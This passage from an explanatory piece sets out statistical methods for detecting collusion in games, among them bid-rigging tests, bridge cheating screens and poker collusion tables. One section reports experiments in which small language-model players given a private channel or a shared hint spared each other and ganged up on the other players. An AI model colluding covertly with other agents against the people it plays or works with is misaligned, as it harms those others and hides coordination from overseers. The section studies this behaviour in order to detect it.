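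The blog also objects that the study dropped many Soviet championship games because a player had no rating. It argues that the stronger player probably won most of these games, so omitting them would leave too many draws in the sample. But a higher normal draw rate at home would make extra draws abroad harder to detect, so this flaw would make the study less likely to find collusion.

Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, treats a game as a contest between the two players and an imaginary third competitor who wins if the game is drawn. If the players have strengths p and q and the third competitor has strength d, the probability of a draw is d/(p + q + d). For two players of strength 1, raising d from 1 to 4 raises the probability of a draw from one third to two thirds. An investigator can test whether d is higher when both players belong to the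 suspected group. Hankin also extends the model to allow for White's advantage.

### Counting help in Diplomacy

Some games let players help a rival openly. In Diplomacy, a unit can strengthen another power's attack or defence by supporting it. In the "no press" version, players cannot send messages, so support is their main way of cooperating. Paquette and colleagues proposed two measures in 2019. The first is the share of all support orders that go to another power. The second is the share of those orders that are effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column below multiplies the two.

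| Players | Support given to other powers | Effective share of that support | Effective help as a share of all support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| People, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Program trained on human games | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| The same program after training against itself | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
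| Program that could not see the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 0.1% |

People who could talk privately gave each other no more support than people who could not talk at all, but their support was three times as likely to matter. The program that could not see the board gave a lot of support, but almost none of it mattered. Counting support alone would have made this program look more cooperative than the others. Counting only effective support can also miss cooperation, because players who cannot send messages use orders as signals, and a support order that achieves nothing may still be an offer of alliance.

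These ratios add up the orders of all seven powers, so they describe a style of play but cannot identify an alliance. To look for an alliance, an investigator would count how often the powers in each pair support each other and divide by the number of chances they had to do so. Rank also matters here, because players often combine to stop a leader from winning.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) took a step towards such a count. It defined two powers as in conflict if either intruded on the other, for instance by ordering a unit into a province the other occupied. It then measured how often pairs stayed at peace, leaving out pairs in which neither could reach the other, and whether conflict on one turn predicted conflict on the next. Programs trained with the paper's main method were at peace less often than the program they started from, but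 their conflicts were about as persistent. These figures are also averages over all pairs, but the same method would work for individual pairs.

### Language models with a secret channel or hint

Zeng and Rudzicz ran games with four language-model players. In one set of games, two players shared a private channel. In another, two players saw the same secret strategic hint, and in a third, no player received secret help. The players were small open-weight models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study tested larger models only on whether they would accept the secret help.

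In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. Each condition had three runs of 50 games, and the help began at game 20. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B were the partners.

| Condition and players | Challenge rate, before → after | Points per game, before → after |
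|---|---|---|
| Channel: partners | 97.6% → 30.7% | 10.33 → 31.80 |
| Channel: other two | 65.3% → 53.4% | 2.99 → 3.06 |
| Hint: partners | 85.0% → 49.5% | 11.88 → 21.89 |
| Hint: other two | 65.0% → 54.8% | 2.36 → 3.08 |
| No help: same pair as the partners | 96.1% → 96.2% | 8.36 → 8.65 |
| No help: other two | 57.2% → 56.4% | 3.90 → 3.89 |

The average gap in points per game grew from about 7 to 29 with the channel and from about 10 to 19 with the hint. The partners challenged less often, but their total challenge rates do not show whom they spared. The seating rule lets at most one partner sit directly after the other while a third player is still in the game. If the partners had spared only each other, their average rate should therefore have fallen by about half, to 49%. With the channel it fell to 31%, so they either challenged the other players less too or were often the last two left.

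Players may also have lost few points by sparing a partner. A challenge earns two points against a bluff and loses one against an honest play, while letting an honest play pass earns two. Challenging therefore scores better on average only when more than about 60% of plays are bluffs, and the partners bluffed about half the time. Some of their improvement may have come from no longer challenging almost every play.

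It is unclear whether opening the channel harmed the other two players. They averaged 3.06 points afterward, which Zeng and Rudzicz compare with 3.89 in the games without help. But these players were averaging only 2.99 before the channel opened, so their scores did not fall.

Cleanup had the opposite pattern. Players collect apples on a grid, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can "zap" a neighbour to freeze it for five steps. Each condition had three runs of 20 games, with 30 steps per game. The channel opened at game 5 for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the hint began at game 10 for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

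| Condition and players | Share of actions that were zaps, before → after | Points per game, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Channel: partners | 64.6% → 64.6% | 6.79 → 5.87 |
| Channel: other two | 25.8% → 1.6% | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Hint: partners | 63.6% → 67.3% | 6.35 → 6.61 |
| Hint: other two | 28.8% → 0.6% | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The partners zapped about as often as before, but the other players' scores collapsed. The partners probably stopped zapping each other and aimed at the other two, who then spent most of the game frozen. Six well-timed hits would freeze a player for all 30 steps. The change in targets would not appear in a count of total attacks. A targeting matrix should show it clearly, but the published rates are not broken down by who zapped whom.

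The score gap grew from about 1 point per game to 6 with the channel, and from almost nothing to 7 with the hint. Nearly all of the increase came from the victims' losses. With the channel, the partners averaged 5.87 points, compared with 5.96 for the same pair in games without help. By these averages, the channel games do not meet the standard for weak collusion, because the partners did not gain.

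Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory because games in the same run share a history. With three runs per condition, only the large changes are convincing.

In the Liar's Bar hint games, a hint at the start of each round told both partners never to challenge each other, even if they suspected a bluff, and to challenge everyone else more aggressively. Partners who then spared each other were following instructions. Zeng and Rudzicz therefore say that these games measure what the hint does when it works as offered, not collusion that the models devised themselves. Such games don't measure how often models form an alliance unprompted.

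About 74% of the channel messages in 31 Liar's Bar games contained a promise not to challenge, and Zeng and Rudzicz state that no prompt asked for these promises. However, the second partner in these games appears to have been told never to challenge the first. The invitation to join the hint alliance included that requirement, and Zeng and Rudzicz say the channel's invitation used the same template with the tool's name and benefits changed. A cleaner test would offer a private channel without mentioning allies, targets or challenges, and record the target of every attack.

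## Testing whether players' actions are coordinated

Counts of attacks show whom each player harms, but partners can also cooperate by timing their actions. Two poker players who raise in the same hands can drive everyone else out, even if neither raises unusually often. An investigator can test for this by checking whether one player's actions help predict the other's. A link between their actions is suspicious only if what all players can see in the game doesn't explain it.

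### Correlation and mutual information

For a yes-or-no action such as raising, the correlation between two players is

ρ = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that each player raises, and p_AB is the probability that both do. It is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

Correlation doesn't suit choices such as fold, call or raise, which are not numbers. Mutual information does. It measures how much learning one player's action reduces uncertainty about the other's:

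I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of actions. The result is in bits. It is zero if the actions are independent, and for two yes-or-no choices it cannot exceed one bit.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, found that mutual information between players' actions was a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and extended the method to poker. Raw mutual information suits rock-paper-scissors because everyone moves at once and the rules and options never change. Two players' actions could still match without collusion if both had noticed that a third likes to play rock.

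In most games the state changes constantly, and players react to the same public events. Suppose Arnold and Brenda face tense and calm states equally often. Each raises with probability 0.8 in a tense state and 0.2 in a calm one, and within each state they choose independently.

| State | Arnold raises | Brenda raises | Both raise | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80% | 80% | 64% | 64% |
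| Calm | 20% | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| All hands | 50% | 50% | 34% | 25% |

Over all hands, the correlation is (0.34 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.36, and the mutual information is 0.096 bits. A standard significance test on 100 hands with this correlation would put the odds against chance at several thousand to one. The correlation isn't due to chance, but the state causes it, and the players have no alliance.

Conditional mutual information removes the effect of the state S by making the comparison within each state and averaging:

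I(X; Y | S) = Σ p(s) Σ p(x, y | s) log₂[p(x, y | s) / (p(x | s)p(y | s))].

In the example it is zero.

A changing state can also hide coordination. Suppose instead that Arnold and Brenda each raise with probability 0.7 in tense hands and 0.3 in calm ones, and take turns to some extent, so that both raise in 45% of tense hands and 5% of calm ones. If they acted independently, both would raise in 49% and 9%. Over all hands, each raises half the time and both raise together 25% of the time, so the raw correlation is zero, but within each state it is −0.19.

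### The test for bid rigging

Economists face the same problem with auctions for public works, where firms submit sealed bids and the lowest wins. Bids rise and fall together because every firm knows how big the job is. A cartel can choose its winner in advance and have the other members submit phony high bids so the auction looks competitive.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, start from a model in which each firm knows its own costs and competes independently. Once the analyst accounts for everything the firms publicly know about one another's costs, their bids should be unrelated. They tested this on 450 bids in 138 auctions for seal coating, a surface treatment for roads, in Minnesota and the Dakotas:

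1. Divide each bid by the government engineer's cost estimate, and use regression to predict the result from the firm's distance to the job, its spare capacity, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distance and capacity. Each auction and each large firm also gets its own constant.
2. Subtract the prediction from the bid. The remainder, or residual, is the part that public facts don't explain.
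3. For each pair of firms, calculate the correlation r between their residuals over the n auctions in which both bid.
4. Compute z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − 3). If the true correlation is zero, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Four of the 23 pairs that had met at least four times failed the test, while chance alone would produce about one failure. The table shows those four and, for comparison, another pair that met often.

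| Firms | Auctions with both | Correlation of residuals | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | −4.66 |
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | −3.32 |
| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | −2.28 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | −2.12 |
| 2 and 5 | 76 | −0.15 | −1.30 |

Bajari and Ye set aside the three pairs that seldom bid against each other and concentrated on firms 2 and 4. Phony bidding would push two firms' bids in opposite directions, because one partner bids high when the other bids low, and they could not think of an omitted cost that would do the same. The owner of firm 2 had also received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s.

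However, the regression itself can produce a negative correlation. Because each auction has its own constant, the residuals within an auction must add up to zero. If three equally variable firms bid independently, the residuals of any two will have a correlation of −0.5. Three was the most common number of bidders in this industry, so zero is the wrong baseline for many of these auctions, and −0.52 may be much less unusual than it looks. This effect cannot fully explain the results, since firms 2 and 5 met even more often and had a correlation of only −0.15. An analyst could settle the matter by simulating independent bids, running the same regression on them and seeing what correlations result.

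Bajari and Ye did not treat the failures as proof of collusion. They used industry experts' beliefs about profit margins to compare competition with two possible cartels, and found that competition had a probability close to 1. They also tested whether firms bid differently depending on who their rivals are, and firms 2 and 5 failed this companion test.

### From bids to moves in a game

A choice model or neural network, fitted to other players' games, estimates the probability that Arnold would raise given the public state and his own cards. His residual is 1 minus that probability if he raised, and the negative of that probability if he didn't. The analyst then correlates Arnold's residuals with Brenda's across the hands in which both could have raised.

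In the tense-and-calm example, a model that ignores the state predicts 0.5 every time, and its residuals have a correlation of 0.36. A model that includes the state predicts 0.8 or 0.2, and the correlation disappears.

A test for correlation between players' actions works best when they move simultaneously. If Brenda acts after Arnold, she can see his move and may legitimately react to it. To judge her response to his raise, the investigator needs to know how an honest player in her seat would respond to the same raise from anyone else. Players' actions can also be correlated innocently because they share habits, and two copies of one program are the extreme case.

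The choice of which hands to include can also affect the correlation between players' actions. Suppose Arnold and Brenda each raise half the time, independently, but the site's records include only hands in which at least one of them raised. In the recorded hands, each raises two-thirds of the time and both raise one-third of the time, which gives a correlation of −0.5. An analyst who didn't know about the filter might conclude that the two were taking turns.

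### Acting on a partner's hidden cards

In games with hidden cards there is a stronger test, because some facts have no legitimate route from one player to another. Arnold can learn about Brenda's cards from her bets and from the cards he can see. Once the analyst holds all of that fixed, her actual cards should make no difference to what he does:

I(Arnold's action; Brenda's hidden cards | everything Arnold could legitimately know) = 0.

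Suppose that when Arnold holds a weak hand and Brenda has just called, he raises in 30 of the 100 hands where her hidden cards are strong and in 10 of the 100 where they are weak. The gap of 20 percentage points is about 3.5 standard errors. An honest player could produce such a gap only by responding to information the analyst had left out, such as how quickly Brenda called, so the record should include timing.

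The patent *System and Method for Detecting Collusion in Online Gaming via Conditional Behavior* (Information Extraction & Transport, 2006) tests for collusion by comparing diagrams of honest and collusive play. Each diagram, called a Bayesian network, has four variables, which are the strength of each player's hand and the action each player takes. Arrows show which variables depend on which. Only the collusive diagram has an arrow from one player's hidden hand to the other's action. A program scores how well each diagram fits the game records and raises an alarm if the collusive one fits better by a large enough margin.

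The inventors tested the method on simulated limit Texas hold'em. Two colluding programs knew each other's cards, and when the better of their two hands was above a set strength, the partner with the weaker hand played as if it held the better one. With a low threshold the programs colluded often, and about 500 games were enough to favour the collusive diagram over all the others. At two higher thresholds it took about 800 and 1,000 games. The payoff-based method of Mazrooei and colleagues needed about 90,000 hands per table, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the colluders in that study could not see each other's cards, so a test for leaked cards would probably miss them altogether.

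The patent's result also somewhat overstates how well the test works, because the colluders followed exactly the kind of rule that the collusive diagram describes. Most honest pairs showed no forbidden arrow, but some did. The diagrams have only four variables and leave out most of the betting history, so a skilled player who reads a rival's earlier bets may appear to know the rival's cards. Adding table position and betting round didn't help with the inventors' programs, but it might help with people.

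### Online bridge

The largest practical trial of this kind of test has been in bridge. Four players form two fixed partnerships, and each player sees only their own 13 cards. They first bid for a contract, which sets how many rounds, or tricks, one side must win. A defender then plays the first card, the opening lead, before seeing any other hand. Partners are supposed to coordinate, and may do so through bids and cards whose meaning they disclose to their opponents, so correlated actions don't prove cheating. Partners are forbidden to tell each other their cards, but they can easily do so by phone when playing online.

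Yan (2010), in *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, proposed a program that works out two sets of reasonable actions for each decision, one using only what the player could legitimately know and the other also using the partner's cards. An action is suspicious if it is only in the second set.

In Yan's example from a real online game, West bid hearts and North doubled, which asked South to name his best suit. South held five diamonds headed by the ace and jack, but only three spades headed by the queen. Based on his own cards and the bidding, he should have bid diamonds, but he bid spades. North turned out to hold six spades headed by the ace and king.

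The same reasoning applies to a penalty double, a bet that the opponents' contract will fail. If defeating the contract takes four tricks, and the doubler can expect two from their own hand but four from the partnership's combined cards, the double is suspicious.

Yan proposed this method without testing it, and pointed out that a single suspicious play may be a lucky guess, a slip of the mouse or a brilliant move. Whether a play is reasonable also depends on the player's skill, and skilled cheaters can avoid plays that would expose them.

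Investigators have since reduced the effect of luck by examining many more deals. Sarah Bell described on Bridge Base Online, a site for playing bridge, how the English Bridge Union handled cases while she chaired its investigations. An expert measured how often honest volunteers found the best opening lead over tens of thousands of hands, and how this varied with their official grade. Investigators could then check whether a suspect led better than even the strongest players. Several analysts also separately examined hundreds of the suspect's hands before comparing conclusions. Unusual actions that sometimes failed counted in the player's favour.

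The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) uses a system called EDGAR ("Everyone Deserves a Game Above Reproach"). The EDGAR Association's *Opening Lead Advice for Beginners & EDGAR's Kit-O-Matic* explains its main method for opening leads. A program first ranks the possible leads using only the leader's own cards and the bidding. It then scores its own choice and the player's by how well each lead works with the partner's cards, ignoring the opponents' hands. Cheating partners would know each other's cards, so a player is suspicious if they regularly outscore the program, and by far more than experts do.

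The Association illustrates this with a simplified program called LeBot. Leaving out ties, LeBot's lead was better 48% of the time against novices and 42% against a dozen experts, but only 11% of the time against a known cheater with over 7,000 deals. Small samples were useless; one player's extreme score came from the only deal on which the player and LeBot had chosen different leads.

A second method addresses Yan's worry about skill. Some leads, such as a low card from a suit headed by the ace and queen, are so risky that good players almost never make them. They work if the partner happens to hold a neighbouring high card. ACBL District 11's *ACBL Computer Based Cheating Detection* (2025), which excerpts articles by EDGAR's developers, reports that the weakest players make such a lead about once in 40 times and the strongest about once in 1,700, but the leads fail about 52% of the time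 at every level of skill. Cheaters make more of them and fail much less often. If a player made 40 of these leads and only 10 failed, the result would be 3.4 standard deviations better than the norm. Skill would be a poor explanation, because better players avoid these leads and do no better when they make them.

EDGAR combines many such clues over hundreds or thousands of deals. The EDGAR Association's *What Does EDGAR Actually Do?* explains that the system compares how well the results fit normal play with how well they fit collusion, but doesn't calculate a probability of cheating. Sealy (2026) reported in *CBCD Update* that the ACBL had screened 80,521 online players by the end of June 2026. The system gave its most serious rating, red, to 1,183 of them (1.5%) and to another 914 players reached through their partners.

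Nobody knows for certain how many of these players cheated. Between February and July 2026, arbitrators found six players responsible in three cases and cleared two in a fourth. In 2024, an arbitration official quoted by ACBL District 11 wrote that the League's evidence in these hearings is a person's analysis of the hands, not EDGAR's statistics. The rulings therefore provide a partial check on EDGAR, but only a small share of accused players go to arbitration.

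Evidence can build up much faster when investigators suspect a specific code. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2024) analyses the bridge professionals Fantoni and Nunes, who were accused of signalling through the way they placed their opening leads on the table. A vertical card supposedly meant that the leader held the ace, king or queen of that suit, and a horizontal card that he didn't. The code matched 83 of 85 leads. This record would be over 10¹⁹ times as probable if the players followed the code 90% of the time as it would be if they placed their cards without regard to what they held. An investigator who found the code by searching the same 85 leads would have to allow for the other codes that might have turned up, but dividing by even a million of them would leave a ratio above 10¹³.

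### Changing one player's action in simulation

When the players are programs, an investigator can do more than look for patterns in records. They can replay a decision, change what Arnold did, and see whether Brenda's probabilities change. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to train agents. Each agent earned a bonus for influencing others, calculated as follows for the effect of agent k on agent j:

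influence = D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)].

The first distribution gives the probability of each action j might take, given the situation s that j observes and what k actually did. The second averages these probabilities over every action k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ.

Suppose Arnold raises half the time, and Brenda raises with probability 0.8 after he raises and 0.2 after he doesn't. Her average is 0.5, so the influence of his raise is

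0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

Influence, averaged over Arnold's actions, equals the conditional mutual information between his action and Brenda's. In the tense-and-calm example, changing Arnold's action leaves Brenda's probability at 0.8 in a tense state and 0.2 in a calm one, so his influence is zero. The replay has to restore everything else that affects Brenda's choice, including her memory of earlier turns. An investigator who cannot rerun the agents has to train a model to predict their actions from records, and omitting a variable can then make the model's estimates wrong, as in any other analysis of records.

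Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in Cleanup and a similar game, Harvest, and found that groups trained with it earned more in total. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could therefore infer from the influencer's movement, without receiving a message, that there was an apple outside its own field of view.

But **players can influence each other without being allied**. A poker player who bluffs an opponent into folding influences them strongly, as does an invader whose victim rushes troops to the border. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that their bonus doesn't account for whether the influence benefits either agent. Its own agents instead maximise either their own control over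 future states or another agent's, so selfishness and altruism are separate settings. An investigator who finds strong influence between Arnold and Brenda still has to find out who gained from it.

### Where these tests fail

**Omitted state variables** are the most common source of false alarms. Bajari and Ye's first regression left out each firm's experience in the U.S. state where it was bidding, and many pairs failed the test. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately suggested the missing factor. Adjusting for the right factor also isn't enough if it is measured badly. In the tense-and-calm example, if the analyst labels the state correctly only 80% of the time, adjusting for the label lowers the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26.

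Adding variables makes the data sparse. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 decisions evenly among 200 detailed states, and two players each raise half the time, independently. The true conditional mutual information is zero, but the usual estimate will average about 0.20 bits, because five decisions in each state nearly always show some pattern by chance. That is twice the raw figure in the tense-and-calm example. To correct for this, the analyst can shuffle one player's actions within each state many times and count how often the shuffled data give an estimate at least as high as the original. Shuffling helps prevent false alarms, but real coordination can still go undetected when there are few decisions to compare. In Bajari and Ye's test, a pair of bidders with seven shared auctions needs a correlation beyond ±0.75 to be significant, while a pair with 67 needs only ±0.24.

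**Delayed coordination** is easy to miss. Arnold may spare Brenda on turn 3 and receive her help on turn 9. The coordination measures that Jaques and colleagues used cover only two consecutive steps, so they would not detect this. An analyst could test longer delays, but checking ten delays in each direction for 91 pairs of players takes 1,820 tests, about 91 of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance. It is better to choose a few delays in advance, based on how soon the game lets a player return a favour.

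**Some alliances don't require correlated moves.** If Arnold and Brenda never attack each other, neither one's action varies, so the mutual information between their actions is zero despite the truce. The targeting matrix would show the truce. Bajari and Ye describe a similar case in auctions, where every firm joins a cartel and bids 1.1 times its competitive bid. The bids pass both of their tests, but the customer pays 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately disguised its bids well enough to pass, but a cartel that succeeded would be unlikely to appear in the court records that such studies rely on.

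## Measuring how much payoff players pass to one another

Partners can avoid suspicious patterns in their moves, but in a constant-sum game they can profit from collusion only by taking payoff from other players. An investigator can look for this transfer directly by estimating how much each move raised or lowered every player's prospects. Mazrooei and colleagues put these estimates in a *collusion table*, which shows how much each agent's actions helped or hurt every agent, including itself.

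### Building a collusion table

The estimates come from a value function, Vⱼ(h), for player j after the sequence h of deals and actions. In poker it uses everyone's hidden cards, which is more information than any one player had. At the end of the hand it equals j's actual winnings.

Suppose the dealer deals once, and then Arnold, Brenda and Charles act once each. Their estimated winnings, in chips, might change like this:

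| Point in the hand | Arnold | Brenda | Charles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the deal | −20 | −25 | +45 |
| After Arnold acts | −23 | −17 | +40 |
| After Brenda acts | −10 | −23 | +33 |
| After Charles acts (final result) | −9 | −21 | +30 |

Arnold's move cost him 3 chips, gave Brenda 8 and cost Charles 5. These changes make up Arnold's column in the collusion table, and the deal has a column of its own:

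| Effect on | Arnold's actions | Brenda's actions | Charles's actions | Chance | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Brenda | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| Charles | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The order of play is only an illustration, but this collusion table is Mazrooei and colleagues' example with one correction. The paper prints +2 for Charles's effect on Arnold, but Charles's column, Arnold's row and the published scores are correct only if the entry is +1.

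In general, the effect of agent k's actions on agent j is

C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(ha) − Vⱼ(h)],

where the sum covers every action a that k took, and h is everything that happened before it.

In a zero-sum game, the players' estimates should add up to zero before and after every move, so each column also adds up to zero. The estimates always do this if they are the expected results of some actual way of playing, but they may not if an analyst fits a separate formula for each seat.

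Each row accounts for one player's result. Every change starts from the estimate that the previous change produced, so together they add up to the final result minus the starting estimate:

uⱼ = Vⱼ(start) + Σₖ C(j, k) + C(j, chance).

In the example, every player's starting estimate is zero. In a real game, it is the value of the player's seat, which in poker is highest for the last player to act.

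Charles won 30 chips. The table shows that the deal was worth 45 chips to him, his own actions cost him 3, and his opponents' actions cost him another 12. Someone who saw only the result would think he had outplayed the other two. One hand proves nothing, so the investigator averages the tables from all the hands that the same agents played together.

### Turning the table into a score

Mazrooei and colleagues used two scores to rank pairs by suspicion. *Total impact* adds up everything that the pair's actions did for the pair:

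TI(a, b) = C(a, a) + C(a, b) + C(b, a) + C(b, b).

For Arnold and Brenda, this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12.

*Marginal impact* measures favouritism. It takes each agent's effect on the partner and subtracts that agent's average effect on everyone else. With three players there is only one other person to compare with, so for Arnold and Brenda it is

MI = [8 − (−5)] + [13 − (−7)] = 33.

| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
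|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Brenda | +12 | +33 |
| Arnold and Charles | −10 | −14 |
| Brenda and Charles | −14 | −19 |

Arnold and Brenda stand out on both scores, which are closely related. Because every column adds up to zero, total impact in a three-player game is the harm that the pair's actions did to the third player, here 5 + 7 = 12. Marginal impact is total impact plus what the two gained from each other's actions, or 12 + 8 + 13 = 33.

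Mazrooei's thesis tried three more scores:

- **Mutual impact** counts only what each agent's actions did for the other, which is 8 + 13 = 21 for Arnold and Brenda.
- **Minimum impact** works out how much each agent's actions gained the pair and takes the smaller figure. Arnold's actions gained them 5 and Brenda's 7, so the score is 5. This guards against pairs in which only one player is doing the helping.
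- **Differential total impact** subtracts the best total impact that either agent has with anyone else at the table. Here it is 12 − (−10) = 22.

Mazrooei recommends using several scores together, but they all combine the same entries, so an error in the value function can distort several of them at once.

### Where value functions come from

Researchers first developed this approach to separate skill from luck. *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a poker hand in which Alice holds a pair of jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. The shared cards include two more sixes, and Bob wins a large pot. Alice arguably played better, since she lost less than most players would have with her cards.

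Their *advantage-sum estimator* corrects for such luck. For each deal, it subtracts the difference between the value after the cards that came and the average value over all the cards that could have come:

adjusted payoff = uⱼ − Σ [Vⱼ(after the deal) − average Vⱼ over all possible deals].

The term in brackets averages zero for any value function, because the probabilities of the cards are known. A poor value function therefore leaves more noise in the result but doesn't bias it. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that every unbiased correction has this form, and that using the true expected payoffs as the value function gives the least noise.

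There are several ways to choose a value function. *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* (Billings and Kan, 2006) presents DIVAT (the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool), which uses an expert's betting rule for two players. Under the rule, if one player's hand is stronger than 70% of hands and the other's is stronger than 90%, the first should bet, the second raise, and the first call. The value of a position is what each player would win on average if both followed the rule from there on.

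Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on 10,000 hands between a human expert and a poker program. It cut the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand. After 500 hands, the corrected results showed that the expert was the better player (p < 0.0001), while the raw results did not (p = 0.23).

An expert has to write such a rule, and DIVAT's works only for one two-player game. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT (the Informed Value Assessment Tool), which learns a value function from past games. MIVAT estimates value as a weighted sum of features, such as the strength of a hand multiplied by the size of the pot, and picks the weights that make the corrected results vary least. It reduced the standard deviation by about 60% in two-player limit poker, but by only 18% in six-player limit poker, from 28.0 to 22.9. White and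 Bowling attribute the smaller reduction to the features, which did not capture the positions of the players still in the hand.

If an analyst learns the weights for each seat separately, the players' estimates may not add up to zero, a problem that arises only with more than two players. White and Bowling fixed this by setting the last seat's weights to minus the sum of all the others. A learned value function for a collusion table needs the same constraint.

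MIVAT needs values only before and after each deal, but a collusion table also needs them between one player's move and the next. In her thesis, Mazrooei therefore worked out a version called PIVAT, which chooses the weights that make the table's entries vary least. She left testing it to future work.

*AIVAT* extends the correction to players' random choices. If a program bluffs one time in ten, the method replaces the value of the action it took with the average value of all the actions it could have taken, weighted by the program's probabilities. It also averages over the private cards the program might have held while playing the same way. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research, the method cut the standard deviation from 3.51 to 0.006 chips when the value function matched the players almost perfectly. When one player called or raised at random, the standard deviation fell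 only from 5.76 to 1.44 chips.

AIVAT helps measure how much a victim loses when two suspects are at the table, but it doesn't show whose actions caused the loss. A colluding program could also bias the result by supplying the probabilities from its honest policy while playing a different one.

### Results for 91 pairs

Mazrooei and colleagues took their value functions from complete strategies. A position's value to each player is what that player would win if everyone followed the strategy for the rest of the hand. To save time, they made the strategies deterministic by always choosing the most probable action. A player who takes the strategy's action therefore doesn't change the estimated value for anyone, so the table records only departures from the strategy.

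They used two such strategies. The fine one was the strong non-colluder's strategy, with 3,700 groups of hands, and the coarse one had 100 groups. They applied both to the 14 poker programs described earlier and averaged each pair's scores over all the tables where the pair played together. The table gives scores in mbb per hand, with ranks among the 91 pairs in brackets.

| Pair | Total impact, fine | Total impact, coarse | Marginal impact, fine | Marginal impact, coarse |
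|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.56 (1) | 88.96 (1) | 109.20 (2) | 110.73 (2) |
| Weak colluders | 38.58 (2) | 30.64 (4) | 45.43 (3) | 41.65 (3) |
| Accidental: strong right and weak right | 37.52 (3) | 34.82 (3) | 119.57 (1) | 123.85 (1) |
| Accidental: strong left and strong right | 34.93 (4) | 36.61 (2) | 21.95 (4) | 35.32 (4) |
| Highest other pair | 9.17 (5) | 13.31 (5) | 5.36 (5) | 13.96 (5) |

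The same four pairs scored well above the rest every time. Two were real colluders and two were accidental colluders. The weak colluders lost money overall, so finding them is a success, but the scores could not separate them from the accidental pairs. With the fine strategy, the weak colluders' total impact score was only 1.06 mbb higher than an accidental pair's, and the 95% confidence interval for each score is about ±15.

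Marginal impact ranked an accidental pair first with both strategies because, by the thesis's figures, that pair gained 82.1 mbb per hand from each other's actions and the strong colluders only 8.6. The other 91.9 mbb of the strong colluders' total impact came from actions that increased the acting player's own payoff. Squeezing an opponent can produce this pattern, since a raise that drives out the third player benefits the raiser too. An investigator who looked only for gifts between partners would have missed most of the gain, and mutual impact ranked the strong colluders only ninth and the weak ones seventeenth.

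Minimum impact and differential total impact both ranked the strong colluders first and the weak ones third.

The thesis also lets readers compare total impact with winnings. If luck and seating even out, whatever a pair won beyond the effect of its own actions must have come from the third player's actions.

| Pair | Joint winnings | From the pair's own actions | From the third player's actions |
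|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | +86.4 | +100.6 | −14.2 |
| Strong defender and strong non-colluder | +38.9 | +2.5 | +36.4 |
| Weak colluders | +24.0 | +38.6 | −14.5 |
| Weak defender and weak non-colluder | −14.2 | −9.6 | −4.6 |

The strong honest pair won more than the weak colluders, but almost all of their winnings came from opponents' mistakes. The collusion table puts those mistakes in the opponents' columns, so they don't count towards the pair's total impact. This is the method's main advantage over a ranking by winnings.

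Mazrooei and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 100,000 hands per table instead of a million, using the coarse strategy. The same four pairs ranked highest. Total impact barely changed, with the strong colluders at 87.67 and the weak ones still fourth at 31.41. Marginal impact changed a lot. The strong colluders fell from 110.73 to 73.01, and the accidental pair that had ranked first fell from 123.85 to 39.20, which put it second.

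With a tenth of the data, an interval of ±15 should widen to about ±47. The accidental pair's score fell by more than that, 85, and the paper doesn't explain why. Nearly all of the drop came from the part of the score that measures what the two players gained from each other's actions, which fell from 89 to 3. Total impact therefore looks more dependable for short matches, at least in this game.

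### When the value function is wrong

The advantage-sum theorem guarantees that a player's corrected payoff is right on average with any value function. It doesn't specify how to divide that payoff among the players who caused it, and Mazrooei's first attempt to do so went badly wrong.

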